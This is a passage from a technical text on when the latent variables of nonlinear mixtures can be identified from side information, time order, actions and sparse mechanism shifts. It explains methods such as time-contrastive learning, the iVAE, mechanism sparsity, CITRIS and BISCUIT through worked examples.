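The results show that independent latents and a smooth, invertible mixing function are not enough to guarantee componentwise recovery. The learned latents can still be useful. Each rival is an invertible function of the true latents, so a classifier with enough labelled examples can use it, but its individual coordinates can't be assumed to match individual true latents. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable evidence that more disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer examples, although they caution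 that few of their models were well disentangled.

Both constructions also assume that the observations are independent draws from a single distribution. Side information such as time order or labels can therefore exclude alternative solutions that fit the pooled data. The constructions require f∘m⁻¹ to be an allowed mixing function, which it may not be if f is restricted. For example, Hyvärinen and Pajunen gave a uniqueness result for angle-preserving (conformal) maps in two dimensions, and Buchholz et al. later proved in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* that conformal maps are identifiable.

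Training itself may favour some solutions as well. In the sensor example, the true mixing function is a simple sum. For totals up to 1, the rival that starts from sensor 2 needs

x₁ = ẑ₂·√(2ẑ₁)
x₂ = √(2ẑ₁).

A network that tends to learn simple functions would probably learn the sum, and so find the lamps. Locatello and colleagues accept that such biases could make disentanglement possible in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But they stress that the bias has to suit the data as well as narrow down the solutions.

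Suppose the apparatus has no separate lamp controls. One dial sets the total brightness and another sets how the light is divided between the lamps, and the operator turns them independently in a way that gives the readings the same distribution as before. The rival latents are now the true ones, up to a rescaling of each. The same network trained on the same readings would still return the two lamp brightnesses, but now it would be wrong. Every run might give that answer, so comparing seeds would not reveal the mistake. To defend the lamp interpretation, a researcher needs a reason from outside the readings to believe that the lamps were set separately.

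## Identifying latents with labels, segments or other side information

Readings often come with a record of when, or under what conditions, someone took them. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) calls an observed auxiliary variable of this kind, written u, the dominant device for making nonlinear latents identifiable again. The method rests on two assumptions. Given u, the latents are independent:

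p(z | u) = p₁(z₁ | u) · … · pₙ(zₙ | u)

The side information u changes the distributions of the latents, while the mixing function f stays the same. False latents then have to be independent under every value of u, which is much harder than being independent in one data set.

### What a second segment exposes

Take two independent normal sources with mean 0, and turn them by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
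ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The covariance of the new pair is half the difference between the two source variances. In a segment where both variances are 1, the covariance is zero and the rotation can't be detected. In a segment with variances 1 and 4, the covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so the new pair can't be independent. But if both variances rise to 4, the covariance is zero again, so the second segment doesn't help detect the rotation.

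For a linear mixture x = Az, let C₁ and C₂ be the covariance matrices of x in the two segments. The columns of A are eigenvectors of C₂C₁⁻¹, and the eigenvalues are the ratios by which the source variances changed. Ratios of 1 and 4 determine the two directions, but if both ratios are 4, every direction is an eigenvector, so the sources have to change by different factors. This method works for the normal sources here, which ordinary ICA can't separate. Engineers were already using changing variances to separate linear mixtures in the 1990s.

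The same idea works against nonlinear alternatives. In the two-lamp example, the false latents that start from sensor 2 are ẑ₁ = x₂²/2 and ẑ₂ = x₁/x₂ for totals up to 1. Suppose the operator runs the second lamp at no more than half power in a second session, so its brightness is uniform between 0 and 0.5. When the total is 0.4, the first lamp's share ẑ₂ can be anything from 0 to 1. When the total is 1, the first lamp must supply at least half, so ẑ₂ is at least 0.5. The false latents are now dependent, although the lamps are still independent. If the operator had really been setting the total and the share independently in both sessions, this dependence would not have appeared.

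One extra session rules out this rival but not necessarily all the others. The intuition for adding more sessions, given in the 2023 review by Hyvärinen and colleagues, is that each segment imposes its own independence constraints on the same mixing function.

The latents don't have to be independent overall. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives an example in which two signals each follow a shared angle u, plus separate noise. The signals are dependent in the pooled data but independent once u is known.

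### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned the idea into a training procedure for time series:

1. Cut the series into segments, for example of equal length.
2. Label every data point with the number of its segment.
3. Train a neural network to predict the label from the data point x. The last hidden layer computes features h(x), and a linear classifier on top of them outputs the probability of each segment.
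4. Discard the classifier and apply linear ICA to h(x).

Nothing in the third step mentions latents. They enter because the best possible classifier has to compute how the density of x differs between segments. For segments of equal length, Bayes' rule gives the log odds of segment τ against segment 1 as

log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x).

Suppose each latent has a density of the form exp[λᵢ(τ)·q(zᵢ)], up to a normalizing constant. The function q is fixed, and only the parameter λᵢ depends on the segment. For a normal latent with mean 0 and variance σ², q(z) = z² and λ = −1/(2σ²). The density of x also contains a Jacobian factor, which accounts for how the mixing function stretches or squeezes space near x. Since f is the same in every segment, this factor cancels in the subtraction, leaving

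Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)]·q(zᵢ) + a constant for each segment.

The network's log odds are a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. If there are as many features as latents and the segments vary enough, the features and the q(zᵢ) must therefore be linear functions of each other.

Suppose two normal latents have variances (1, 1), (1, 4) and (4, 1) in three segments. The log odds of the second segment against the first are 0.375·z₂² − 0.69, and those of the third against the first are 0.375·z₁² − 0.69. An ideal classifier therefore has to compute both squares, however complicated the mixing function is. If the variances were instead (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9), both log odds would depend only on z₁² + z₂², which any rotation of the latents leaves unchanged. The formal condition for enough variation is that the matrix of differences λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1), with a row for each segment and a column for each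 latent, has full column rank.

With only the first two segments, the classifier would compute z₂² and ignore z₁, because a latent whose distribution doesn't change between segments doesn't affect the log odds. Two segments are therefore not enough here, though they were for linear mixing. Hyvärinen and Morioka use this effect for dimension reduction, since the method finds the latents that change and drops the rest.

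The linear ICA step can separate the q(zᵢ) only if they are independent in the pooled data as well as within segments. It returns squares or absolute values of the latents, so their signs are lost. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the signs can be recovered in principle when q depends only on |z| and is monotonic in |z|, because the surface where zᵢ = 0 divides the data space into two halves. They acknowledge that this may be very difficult in practice.

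In their simulations, they mixed 20 latents using neural networks of varying depth. For nonlinear mixtures, the method recovered q(z) reasonably well, while a linear ICA method, an older nonlinear ICA method and an autoencoder all failed. Accuracy rose with the number of segments and fell with the depth of the mixing network. They also trained the method on magnetic brain recordings from nine people at rest, and the learned features helped classify the type of stimulus the same people received in other sessions. This shows that the features are useful, but it can't show that the method found the true latents, because nobody knows what those are for a brain recording.

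### Generalized contrastive learning

A label such as temperature or time of day need not come in segments. In their 2019 paper, Hyvärinen and colleagues replaced the prediction of u with a yes-or-no question. They take the real pairs (x, u), make a second data set by shuffling the u values among the data points, and train a network to tell the real pairs from the shuffled ones. The network's log odds must have the form

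r(x, u) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u),

a sum in which each term contains u and a single feature.

For an ideal classifier, the log odds equal log p(x | u) − log p(x). The Jacobian factor cancels again, which leaves

Σᵢ log pᵢ(zᵢ | u) − log p(z).

Only the first part depends on u, and it splits into one term for each latent. The classifier's formula splits into one term for each feature. The proof shows that both splits are possible only if each latent corresponds to one feature. Differentiating both expressions with respect to two different features makes the classifier's side zero, since no term contains both. The other side has 2n unknowns for each pair of features, which describe how the n latents depend on that pair. Each value of u gives a linear equation in these unknowns. Subtracting the equation for a reference value from those for 2n other values leaves 2n equations. If these are linearly independent,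 all the unknowns must be zero, and each latent is then an invertible function of a single feature.

Hyvärinen and colleagues call the requirement on these 2n + 1 values the Assumption of Variability, and say it is the only one of their assumptions that is clearly not weak or natural. The theorem doesn't restrict the latents to a particular family of distributions, and it shows how to recover the latents rather than their squares. But it requires the features together to be an invertible function of x. The experiments did not enforce invertibility, and the method performed about as well as time-contrastive learning.

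The assumption always fails for families with a single changing parameter, like the normal latents with changing variances above. A separate theorem covers these families, but it guarantees recovery only up to a linear map of the q(zᵢ). Hyvärinen and colleagues add that normal latents whose means and variances both change are also too simple, but this doesn't follow from their own condition, which requires that the first and second derivatives of the relevant functions, here z and z², not be proportional. The derivatives are (1, 0) for z and (2z, 2) for z², and these are not proportional.

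### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem and colleagues built the auxiliary variable into a generative model. An ordinary variational autoencoder assumes one fixed distribution for the latents. Theirs, the identifiable variational autoencoder or iVAE, lets the distribution depend on u:

p(zᵢ | u) ∝ Qᵢ(zᵢ)·exp[ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ)·λᵢⱼ(u) ], with j running from 1 to k

This is an exponential family. The fixed functions Tᵢⱼ, called sufficient statistics, determine which features of a latent's distribution can change, and the parameters λᵢⱼ(u) determine how much each changes. A normal latent whose mean μ and variance σ² both change has k = 2, with statistics z and z² and parameters μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). The observation x = f(z) + ε may have more dimensions than z.

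The main theorem has four conditions:

- The noise ε has a characteristic function (the Fourier transform of its distribution) that is non-zero almost everywhere.
- The mixing function f is injective.
- The statistics Tᵢⱼ are differentiable almost everywhere, and the k statistics of each latent are linearly independent.
- There are nk + 1 values of u, written u₀ to u_nk, for which the nk × nk matrix L is invertible. Its columns are the differences λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(u_nk) − λ(u₀).

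If a second model with latents z̃ and statistics T̃ gives the same distribution of x for every u, then

T(z) = A·T̃(z̃) + c

for an invertible matrix A and a constant vector c. (With noise, the same relation holds between the two models' inverse mixing functions.)

The proof has three steps. The first step removes the noise. Adding independent noise multiplies a distribution's Fourier transform by a known factor, which is the same for both models and so divides out. The second step takes logarithms and subtracts the equation for u₀ from the others. As in time-contrastive learning, the terms that don't depend on u cancel, leaving LᵀT(z) = L̃ᵀT̃(z̃) + b, where L̃ is the second model's version of L and b is a constant. Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives the result. The third step uses the condition on the statistics to show that A is invertible.

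For two normal latents with changing means and variances, n = 2 and k = 2, so the theorem requires five segments. The following five are sufficient.

| Segment | Mean, variance of z₁ | Mean, variance of z₂ | Column of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (reference) |
| u₁ | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| u₂ | 0, 4 | 0, 1 | (0, 0.375, 0, 0) |
| u₃ | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| u₄ | 0, 1 | 0, 4 | (0, 0, 0, 0.375) |

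The four columns are linearly independent, so L is invertible. If the two latents had the same mean and variance as each other in every segment, the last two numbers in each column would repeat the first two, and no number of segments would make L invertible.

Ten such latents would require 21 segments. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) notes that results for general mixing functions usually need environments in proportion to the number of latents. It proves that two auxiliary environments are enough for the more modest aim of finding the causal graph among observed variables.

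Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on simulated data with five latents and 40 segments of 1,000 points each. They paired each learned latent with a true one and averaged the correlations. The iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the latents. Those three models did not use the segment labels, so the gap measures how much the labels help recovery.

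The published paper also claimed that the theorem held for discrete observations, such as binary data. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrigendum because the proof contained an error. The theorem requires an injective map from latents to observations, and no such map exists from a continuous latent to an observation with only a few possible values. Their simulations suggest that the latents may still be recoverable, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

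### When only the means move

The main theorem recovers T(z) linearly but does not recover z component by component, because the matrix A can still mix the statistics of different latents. Khemakhem and colleagues prove two more theorems that remove this mixing. When k ≥ 2, it suffices that the statistics are twice differentiable and f has second-order cross-derivatives. When k = 1, the theorem requires that the statistic is not monotonic and f has continuous derivatives.

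Monotonicity matters for a geometric reason. Suppose T(z) = z² and the learned latents satisfy z₁² = a·z̃₁² + b·z̃₂², with a and b both positive. The left side is zero along a curve, but the right side is zero only at one point. One of the weights must therefore be zero, so z₁ depends on only one learned latent. The argument fails for T(z) = z, which has no minimum.

That case arises when normal latents keep a fixed variance and u moves only their means. If both variances are 1 and the means in three segments are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), then L is invertible and the main theorem applies. But rotating the latents by 45 degrees leaves them independent and normal with variance 1 in every segment. Only their means change, and the model allows any means. Adding segments doesn't help, because the same rotation preserves independence and variance in those too.

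| What u changes in n normal latents | k | Values of u in the theorem | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances only | 1 | n + 1 | Componentwise |
| Means only | 1 | n + 1 | Linear |
| Means and variances | 2 | 2n + 1 | Componentwise |

Linear recovery still rules out all the nonlinear alternatives. Linear ICA can remove the remaining rotation if the latents are also independent in the pooled data and at most one of them is normally distributed there. Independence would be plausible if, say, someone had set the two means separately and at random, but not if both means rose over the course of the day.

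### Concept modulation models

The proofs above share a step: compare the density under one value of u with the density under a reference value, so that the mixing function drops out. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, make this step general. In their framework an attribute (u, in the notation used here) selects a modulator, the modulator sets the distribution of the latents, and the latents generate the observation. The central quantity is the attribute potential:

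Δ(z; u) = log p(z | u) − log p(z | u₀)

If two models agree on the data for every observed attribute, then an invertible map between their latents carries each potential of one model to the matching potential of the other. To prove identifiability, a researcher only has to find which maps can do this. Yi and colleagues show that the results on nonlinear ICA, the iVAE and several kinds of causal model fit this framework. Researchers still need specific arguments, such as the one above about curves and points, to determine whether recovery is componentwise or linear.

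It also describes what can still be recovered when u varies too little. Suppose the density of z is proportional to q(z)·exp(⟨v(u), z⟩), where q is a fixed function, ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and the vector v(u) depends on the attribute u. If the differences v(u) − v(u₀) span the whole latent space (the rank condition), the latents are recovered up to an invertible linear map and a constant. If there are three latents and the attributes only affect the first two, the rank condition fails, but that pair is still recovered up to a linear map, while the third learned latent can be almost anything.

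Yi and colleagues also ask when two models that agree on observed attributes must agree on new ones. In general they need not, because a model can change v(u) at an unseen attribute without changing its predictions for the observed ones. They must agree if the potentials combine in a known way. For example, if the effects of two drugs on the log density add, data on no drug and on each drug alone determine the distribution under both together. If the drugs interact, the combination has to be observed too.

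The potentials must be finite, so the latents must have the same range of possible values under every attribute. This excludes experiments that fix a latent at a single value. It also excludes the half-power lamp, because brightnesses above 0.5 never occur in the second session. Yet that session did let us identify a false solution.

### Choosing u and checking that it varies enough

The variable u can be, for example, a time segment, an experimental condition, a class label, the person or country a measurement came from, or a sound recorded with an image. In a time series, u can also be the recent past, which makes use of the latents' autocorrelation. A record of which observations belong together may also help. In *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026), the label identifies which trajectories came from the same physical system. The hidden factors are constant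 within each system, so this is a limiting case of the iVAE setting, and the method relies on its own training objective.

The label u has to bring information from outside the observation x, so a researcher can't compute it from x. Suppose x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and u = x₁. Given u, z₁ equals u − z₂, so the latents are completely dependent. If any function of x did work as a label, it would contradict the impossibility result for unlabelled data.

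The mixing function also must not depend on u. If sensors shift between recording sessions, the Jacobian factors no longer cancel, and a classifier can identify the session from the shift. Hyvärinen and Morioka had a related problem with their brain recordings, where a single classifier trained to tell apart all segments from all sessions mainly learned artefacts that differed between sessions. They therefore gave each session and person a separate final classifier on top of shared features, so that no classifier had to tell sessions apart.

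Two latents' variances can both change a great deal and still leave L singular, for example if one is always twice the other. Variances of u and u² avoid this problem because they change at different rates. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that if the parameters vary randomly and independently, L is invertible with probability one. But an invertible matrix can still be so close to singular that small errors in the data cause large errors in the latents.

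We can use the formula for the log odds to check whether data meet the condition. We train a classifier with a wide final layer to predict u, and record its log odds against a reference value for many data points. We then subtract the average for each value of u, and count the singular values of the resulting table that are clearly larger than those obtained after shuffling the labels. With an ideal classifier, this count equals the rank of L, so a count below nk means the data don't meet the condition. A count of at least nk doesn't guarantee componentwise recovery, because the example with moving means would pass this check.

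Classification accuracy is a weaker guide. Accuracy no better than chance suggests that u barely affects the latents, or that training failed. But a method can also reach high accuracy without recovering the latents. Khemakhem and colleagues built a data set in which the average of one observed variable changed so much between segments that this variable was enough to tell them apart. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments well without unmixing anything, and did not recover the latents. The iVAE, which has to fit the whole distribution of x, did not have this problem. The guarantees for all these methods assume unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that neither generalized contrastive learning nor the iVAE came with guidance on sample size.

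Checking that the latents are independent given u is harder, because the learned latents may be independent even if the true ones are not. In the light tunnel program where green follows red, suppose u changes only the variances of the noise terms, U_R and U_G. An algorithm that assumes independence will then recover these noise terms instead of the colours, so its latents will pass every test of independence even though none of them is the green LED.

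The review by Hyvärinen and colleagues describes an extension called Independently Modulated Component Analysis, which allows dependent latents as long as u doesn't affect the dependence. With normal noise, the extension applies to the tunnel example if u changes only the variance of U_R. If u also changes the variance of U_G, it changes the term in the log density that links R and G, so the extension no longer applies.

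## Identifying latents from time, actions and sparse dynamics

The impossibility results for nonlinear mixing rely on samples being independent, so that their order carries no information. The order of frames in a video does carry information. If two latents evolve independently, the present value of one is independent of the other's present and past values. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the learned latents must meet the same condition at every lag, which adds many constraints.

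Suppose two independent normal latents have mean 0 and variance 1, and successive values correlate at 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Turning the pair by 45 degrees, as before, gives ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Within a frame, the new pair has covariance zero. But the covariance between ẑ₁ in one frame and ẑ₂ in the frame before is (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4, so the new pair is not independent over time. If both latents had the same autocorrelation at every lag, the covariance between ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ would be zero at every lag and the turn could not be detected.

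In 2014, Sprekeler and colleagues used this kind of evidence to prove identifiability for general nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues think this was probably the first such proof. It assumes that every latent has a different autocorrelation function, which is often unrealistic.

### Permutation-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka removed that requirement in 2017 with permutation-contrastive learning. They show a network pairs of frames. Some pairs are consecutive, and others combine a frame with one from a random time. The network learns to tell the two kinds apart, and its log odds must have the form

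Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x(t)), hᵢ(x(t − 1))),

so that each term compares one feature with its own previous value. This is the contrastive method for labelled data with the previous frame as the auxiliary variable. The Jacobian factors cancel as before, which leaves one term per latent for how strongly its present value depends on its last one.

The theorem assumes that the latents are independent of one another and stationary, and that each depends on its own past in a sufficiently non-Gaussian way. The last assumption is needed because, for two Gaussian latents with the same autocorrelation, the log odds depend only on the squared lengths of z(t) and z(t − 1) and on the sum z₁(t)z₁(t − 1) + z₂(t)z₂(t − 1), and rotating the latents changes none of these. When all the assumptions hold, the method recovers each latent up to a monotonic rescaling. It does not cover latents that influence each other, such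 as the positions of a robot and a ball it pushes.

### Sparse changes and heavy-tailed innovations

SlowVAE, a variational autoencoder by Klindt and colleagues, relies on the observation that most things in a video barely change from one frame to the next, while a few change a lot. It gives each latent's change a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, such as the Laplace distribution, whose log density falls in proportion to the absolute size of the change. If one of two latents changes by 1 and the other stays the same, the absolute changes add up to 1 in the true coordinates and to 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 after a 45-degree rotation, so the rotated coordinates make this typical event less probable. A normal distribution would depend on the squared changes instead, which add up to 1 in both coordinate systems. SlowVAE needs the assumed distribution to have the right shape, and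 it treats the latents as independent.

LEAP, by Yao and colleagues, lets latents influence each other over time. In its linear version,

z(t) = B·z(t − 1) + ε(t),

where the innovations ε(t) are the parts of the new values that the past does not predict. They have to be independent and non-Gaussian, with Laplace-like distributions, and B has to be invertible. A second version allows nonlinear dynamics, but the distributions of the innovations must then change between recorded regimes.

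A related theorem by Yao and colleagues needs no sparsity, but it requires the past to do more than shift the mean of a latent's next value. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues point out in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) that this excludes the simplest dynamic model, which has normal noise of constant variance. Their own approach can handle that model if actions or past latents affect only some of the latents.

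### Counting edges

The model of Lachapelle and colleagues has an observation equation and a transition model:

x(t) = f(z(t)) + noise
p(z(t) | past latents, past actions) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ(t) | the parents of zᵢ)

The action a is an observed auxiliary variable, such as a command to a robot or the number of an experimental condition. The parents of zᵢ are the actions and past latents that affect it. One graph contains the edges from actions to latents, and another those from past latents to present ones. Latents must not affect each other within a frame, and their number must be known. The mixing function f can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse.

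Suppose an action shifts z₁ by 1 and leaves z₂ unchanged, and the two latents are otherwise independent normal variables with variance 1. This is the means-only case, in which the auxiliary-variable theorems could not rule out a rotation. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the action shifts ẑ₁ by 0.71 and ẑ₂ by −0.71, so the graph has two edges from the action instead of one. A training method that penalizes edges will therefore favor the true coordinates over the rotated ones.

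The general argument starts from two models that fit the data equally well. An invertible map v then turns the learned latents into the true ones. Take the logarithm of the transition density, and differentiate it once with respect to the present latents and once with respect to an action. The Jacobian term drops out again, leaving

Ĥ = (Dv)ᵀ H,

where H and Ĥ hold these second derivatives for the true and the learned model, and Dv is the matrix of derivatives of v. An entry of H is zero wherever the graph has no edge. If v mixes latents, (Dv)ᵀ generally fills in some of the zeros, and the learned graph then needs more edges.

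The theorem's three main conditions are that the learned model matches the distribution of the observations exactly, the actions have "sufficient influence", and the learned graph has no more edges from actions than the true graph. The learned graph is then a relabelled copy of the true graph. The learned coordinates may still mix latents, but coordinate i can contain true latent j only if every action that affects latent i also affects latent j.

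| What the actions move | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|
| a moves z₁, b moves z₂, c moves z₃ | Componentwise recovery |
| a moves z₁ and z₂, b moves z₁ and z₃, c moves z₂ and z₃ | Componentwise recovery |
| a moves z₁, b moves z₂ and z₃ | z₁ separately, z₂ and z₃ as a block |
| a moves z₁, nothing moves z₂ or z₃ | z₁ only |
| a moves all three | No separation |

The second row shows that actions do not have to be precise, since overlapping actions can separate latents that no single action isolates. In the fourth row, the learned versions of z₂ and z₃ may even depend on z₁. For example, if z₂ and z₃ are independent standard normal variables, the learned versions could be the original pair rotated by an angle that depends on z₁. The rotated pair would have the same distribution whatever the value of z₁, so an action on z₁ would not reveal the mixing.

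### Two latents that always change together

In the third row, b always moves z₂ and z₃ together. Suppose it moves them by (1, 1) at low strength and by (2, 4) at high strength. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees changes these shifts to (1.41, 0) and (4.24, 1.41). Both descriptions need two edges from b, so the penalty is the same for both, and z₂ and z₃ stay mixed.

If the shifts were (1, 1) and (2, 2), the turn would give (1.41, 0) and (2.83, 0). The turned graph would need only one edge, so the penalty would select the wrong coordinates. The condition of sufficient influence excludes this case because, in this example, it requires b to move the two latents in varying proportions.

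Edges over time can also separate latents. Lachapelle and colleagues imagine a video of a tree, a robot and a ball, with their horizontal positions as the latents. Each position depends on its own past. The tree can block the robot or the ball, and the robot can push the ball. This graph allows componentwise recovery without any actions, if the influence over time varies enough. If the robot also follows the ball, the two have the same parents and the same children (the latents they affect in later frames), so they stay mixed, but the theorem still guarantees recovery of the tree. An action that moves only the robot would separate it from the ball.

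The graphical criterion for complete recovery combines both kinds of edge. Formally, for every latent i,

(⋂ over children j of i: parents of j) ∩ (⋂ over parents j of i: children of j) ∩ (⋂ over actions ℓ on i: latents that ℓ affects) = {i}.

The criterion requires that no other latent has all of latent i's parents, children and actions. It holds whenever every latent affects its own future and no two latents affect each other directly.

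### When fewer edges mislead

Sparsity of the true graph is not enough if the dynamics are too simple. Lachapelle and colleagues construct a linear example in which the wrong coordinates have the sparser graph over time. A small version, with normal noise of equal variance, is

z₁(t) = 0.6·z₁(t − 1) + 0.2·z₂(t − 1) + ε₁
z₂(t) = 0.2·z₁(t − 1) + 0.6·z₂(t − 1) + ε₂.

In the turned coordinates, ẑ₁ keeps 0.8 of its previous value, ẑ₂ keeps 0.4 of its own, and neither affects the other. The turned graph therefore has two edges over time, while the true graph has four. If an action moves only z₁, it adds one edge to the true graph and two to the turned graph, bringing the totals to five and four. Limiting the total number of edges would still favour the turned graph, which is wrong. A separate limit of one edge from the action would rule it out.

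The theorem for edges over time avoids this problem by requiring the influence of past latents to vary with circumstances, which rules out a fixed linear rule. Its most general form also requires either actions or dynamics that depend on more than the previous frame. A version for a narrower family of distributions, which includes normal noise with constant variance, drops the second requirement but still excludes the linear example.

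Experiments that measure each case only once provide less variation. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to cells that had genes switched off or were exposed to a drug. A barcode or similar record identifies the perturbation each cell received but not the biological processes it affected, so the model has to learn the edges from perturbations to processes. If one perturbation affects two processes, it supplies only one contrast with untreated cells, like the single shift of (1, 1). Lachapelle and colleagues show that their condition then fails. It can hold if researchers know that several perturbations affect the same processes, even if they don't know which processes those are.

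### How much the penalty helps in simulations

In practice, the model is a variational autoencoder that learns a probability for each possible edge. The original version, as Lopez and colleagues describe it, subtracts a multiple of the summed probabilities from the training objective. Lachapelle and colleagues later replaced this penalty with a cap on the expected number of edges. They start with every edge allowed and lower the cap gradually to keep the model from settling on a sparse graph too early.

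Tests of the method used simulated data with ten latents, ten actions and a random neural network as the mixing function. The table shows the average correlation between learned and true latents after matching them one to one. Its last column counts the dependencies between learned and true latents that the theory allows, where 10 means componentwise recovery and 100 means no restriction.

| Chance that an action affects a latent | Correlation without the cap | Correlation with the cap | Dependencies allowed |
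|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 45.0 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 25.8 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 15.8 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 | 15.8 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 45.0 |

The sparsest graphs do not give the best results, because many of their latents are not affected by any action. At 90% density, most actions affect nearly every latent, and the cap on the number of edges no longer helps. These runs set the cap to the true number of edges, which a researcher would not normally know. In other experiments, a selection method that does not require knowing the true latents usually chose a reasonable cap, though not always the best one.

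When Lachapelle and colleagues violated the condition of sufficient influence, the cap still raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.86 for actions but did not improve it for dependencies over time. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for recovery, but they may not all be necessary.

### Knowing the target or only the pattern

CITRIS, which Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs a more detailed record, showing which causal variables someone acted on in each frame but not how strongly. The model divides its learned coordinates into one group per variable, plus a group for everything else. It predicts each variable's group using only the previous frame and the record for that variable.

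CITRIS guarantees block recovery of only the part of each variable that the interventions change. If a variable is a position in the plane and the interventions only move it sideways, the vertical part may not be recovered. The record of interventions on one variable also must not determine the record for another, so CITRIS cannot separate two variables that the experimenter always acts on together. Its advantage over mechanism sparsity, which leaves the order of the latents open, is that it matches each group of latents to a named variable. CITRIS failed to recover the inputs of the light tunnel when Gamella and colleagues tested it, so a detailed record of interventions does not guarantee success on real data.

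BISCUIT (2023), also by Lippe and colleagues, does not require known targets. It assumes that at each step, an agent either interacts with a given variable or does not. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) explains that a network predicts these hidden binary interactions from the recorded action and the previous frame. Each variable needs a distinct pattern of interactions, and n variables require at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 different actions.

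Eight variables require at least five actions, one of which can be "do nothing". The other four give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 patterns in which at least one action affects the variable, which is enough for eight variables. Three would give only seven patterns, one fewer than needed.

BISCUIT can therefore separate some latents that the action rule of Lachapelle and colleagues leaves mixed. Suppose action a affects z₁ and z₂, while b affects only z₂. BISCUIT can separate the two latents because their patterns are distinct. The action rule allows the learned z₁ to contain z₂, because every action that affects z₁ also affects z₂. But BISCUIT assumes that each effect is a switch, and a motor whose force changes a latent's behaviour gradually would break that assumption.

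| Method | Record for each frame | Interactions that separate two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism sparsity | The action taken | Each latent responds to an action that the other does not, unless edges over time separate them |
| CITRIS | Which variables someone acted on | The record for one does not determine the record for the other |
| BISCUIT | The action taken | The two on-off patterns differ, and are not exact opposites |

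### Designing the recording

To apply these results to the light tunnel, an experimenter would keep the images in order and log every command with its time. The camera settings would have to stay fixed, since all the theorems assume one mixing function. Some commands should move a single input or a small group, with overlaps that differ from input to input. Each command should occur at several strengths and from several starting states. A master switch that changes all three lamp colours and both filter angles at once would not help to separate them, because it has edges to every latent in the true coordinates and can also have edges to every latent in mixed coordinates.

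If every latent directly affects every other, a better log of actions won't make the latents identifiable. The graph over time already has every possible edge, so mixing the latents adds none, and sparsity in the graph can't rule out the mixtures. Actions that each affect only a few latents could still separate them, if the experimenter has such actions.

The time between images matters too. In the program where green follows red, an image might come only after green has adjusted, and the two colours would then depend on each other within a single frame. Lachapelle and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, which they consider reasonable when sampling is fast enough, because no cause acts instantly. A later extension of CITRIS allows effects within a frame, but it requires interventions that switch those effects off and a record of which variables the experimenter acted on.

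## Identifying causal latents from interventions and sparse mechanism shifts

Sequencing a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so a laboratory can't record the same cell before and after a treatment. Instead, it can measure one batch of untreated cells and other batches that each received a different treatment. Each batch is an environment, and the data have no time order and no pairing between cells. The latents may also affect each other within a single measurement, which most time-series methods rule out.

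### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Under the independent causal mechanisms principle, a causal process consists of autonomous modules that, in the words of Schölkopf and colleagues, "do not inform or influence each other". Each module is a mechanism, the conditional distribution of one variable given its direct causes. Changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing some of the mechanisms gives no information about the rest. Schölkopf and colleagues make the condition about information exact by treating each mechanism as a string of bits. Two mechanisms are independent if compressing their strings together saves no space over compressing them separately.

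Variables can depend strongly on each other even when their mechanisms are independent. Schölkopf and colleagues imagine records of altitude A and average temperature T from weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes, P(A), differs between the countries, but P(T | A) should be nearly the same, because the same physics makes high places cold.

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is about how such distributions change. Write the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms:

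P(z₁, …, zₙ) = Πᵢ P(zᵢ | direct causes of zᵢ)

According to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, small changes in a distribution tend to alter only some of the factors in its causal factorization.

The hypothesis is meant to follow from the first part of the principle. A joint distribution can change only if at least one mechanism does, and changing one mechanism does not change the others. An outside cause that acts on one mechanism therefore changes one factor. But the principle does not specify how many mechanisms an outside cause acts on. If the supply voltage in the light tunnel drops, all three lamp colours may dim at once, even though their mechanisms are autonomous. So the hypothesis needs a further premise, that most outside causes act on only a few mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues call the hypothesis a consequence of the principle in their introduction, but when they state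 it, they write only that it is consistent with the principle. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* lists the two as separate principles.

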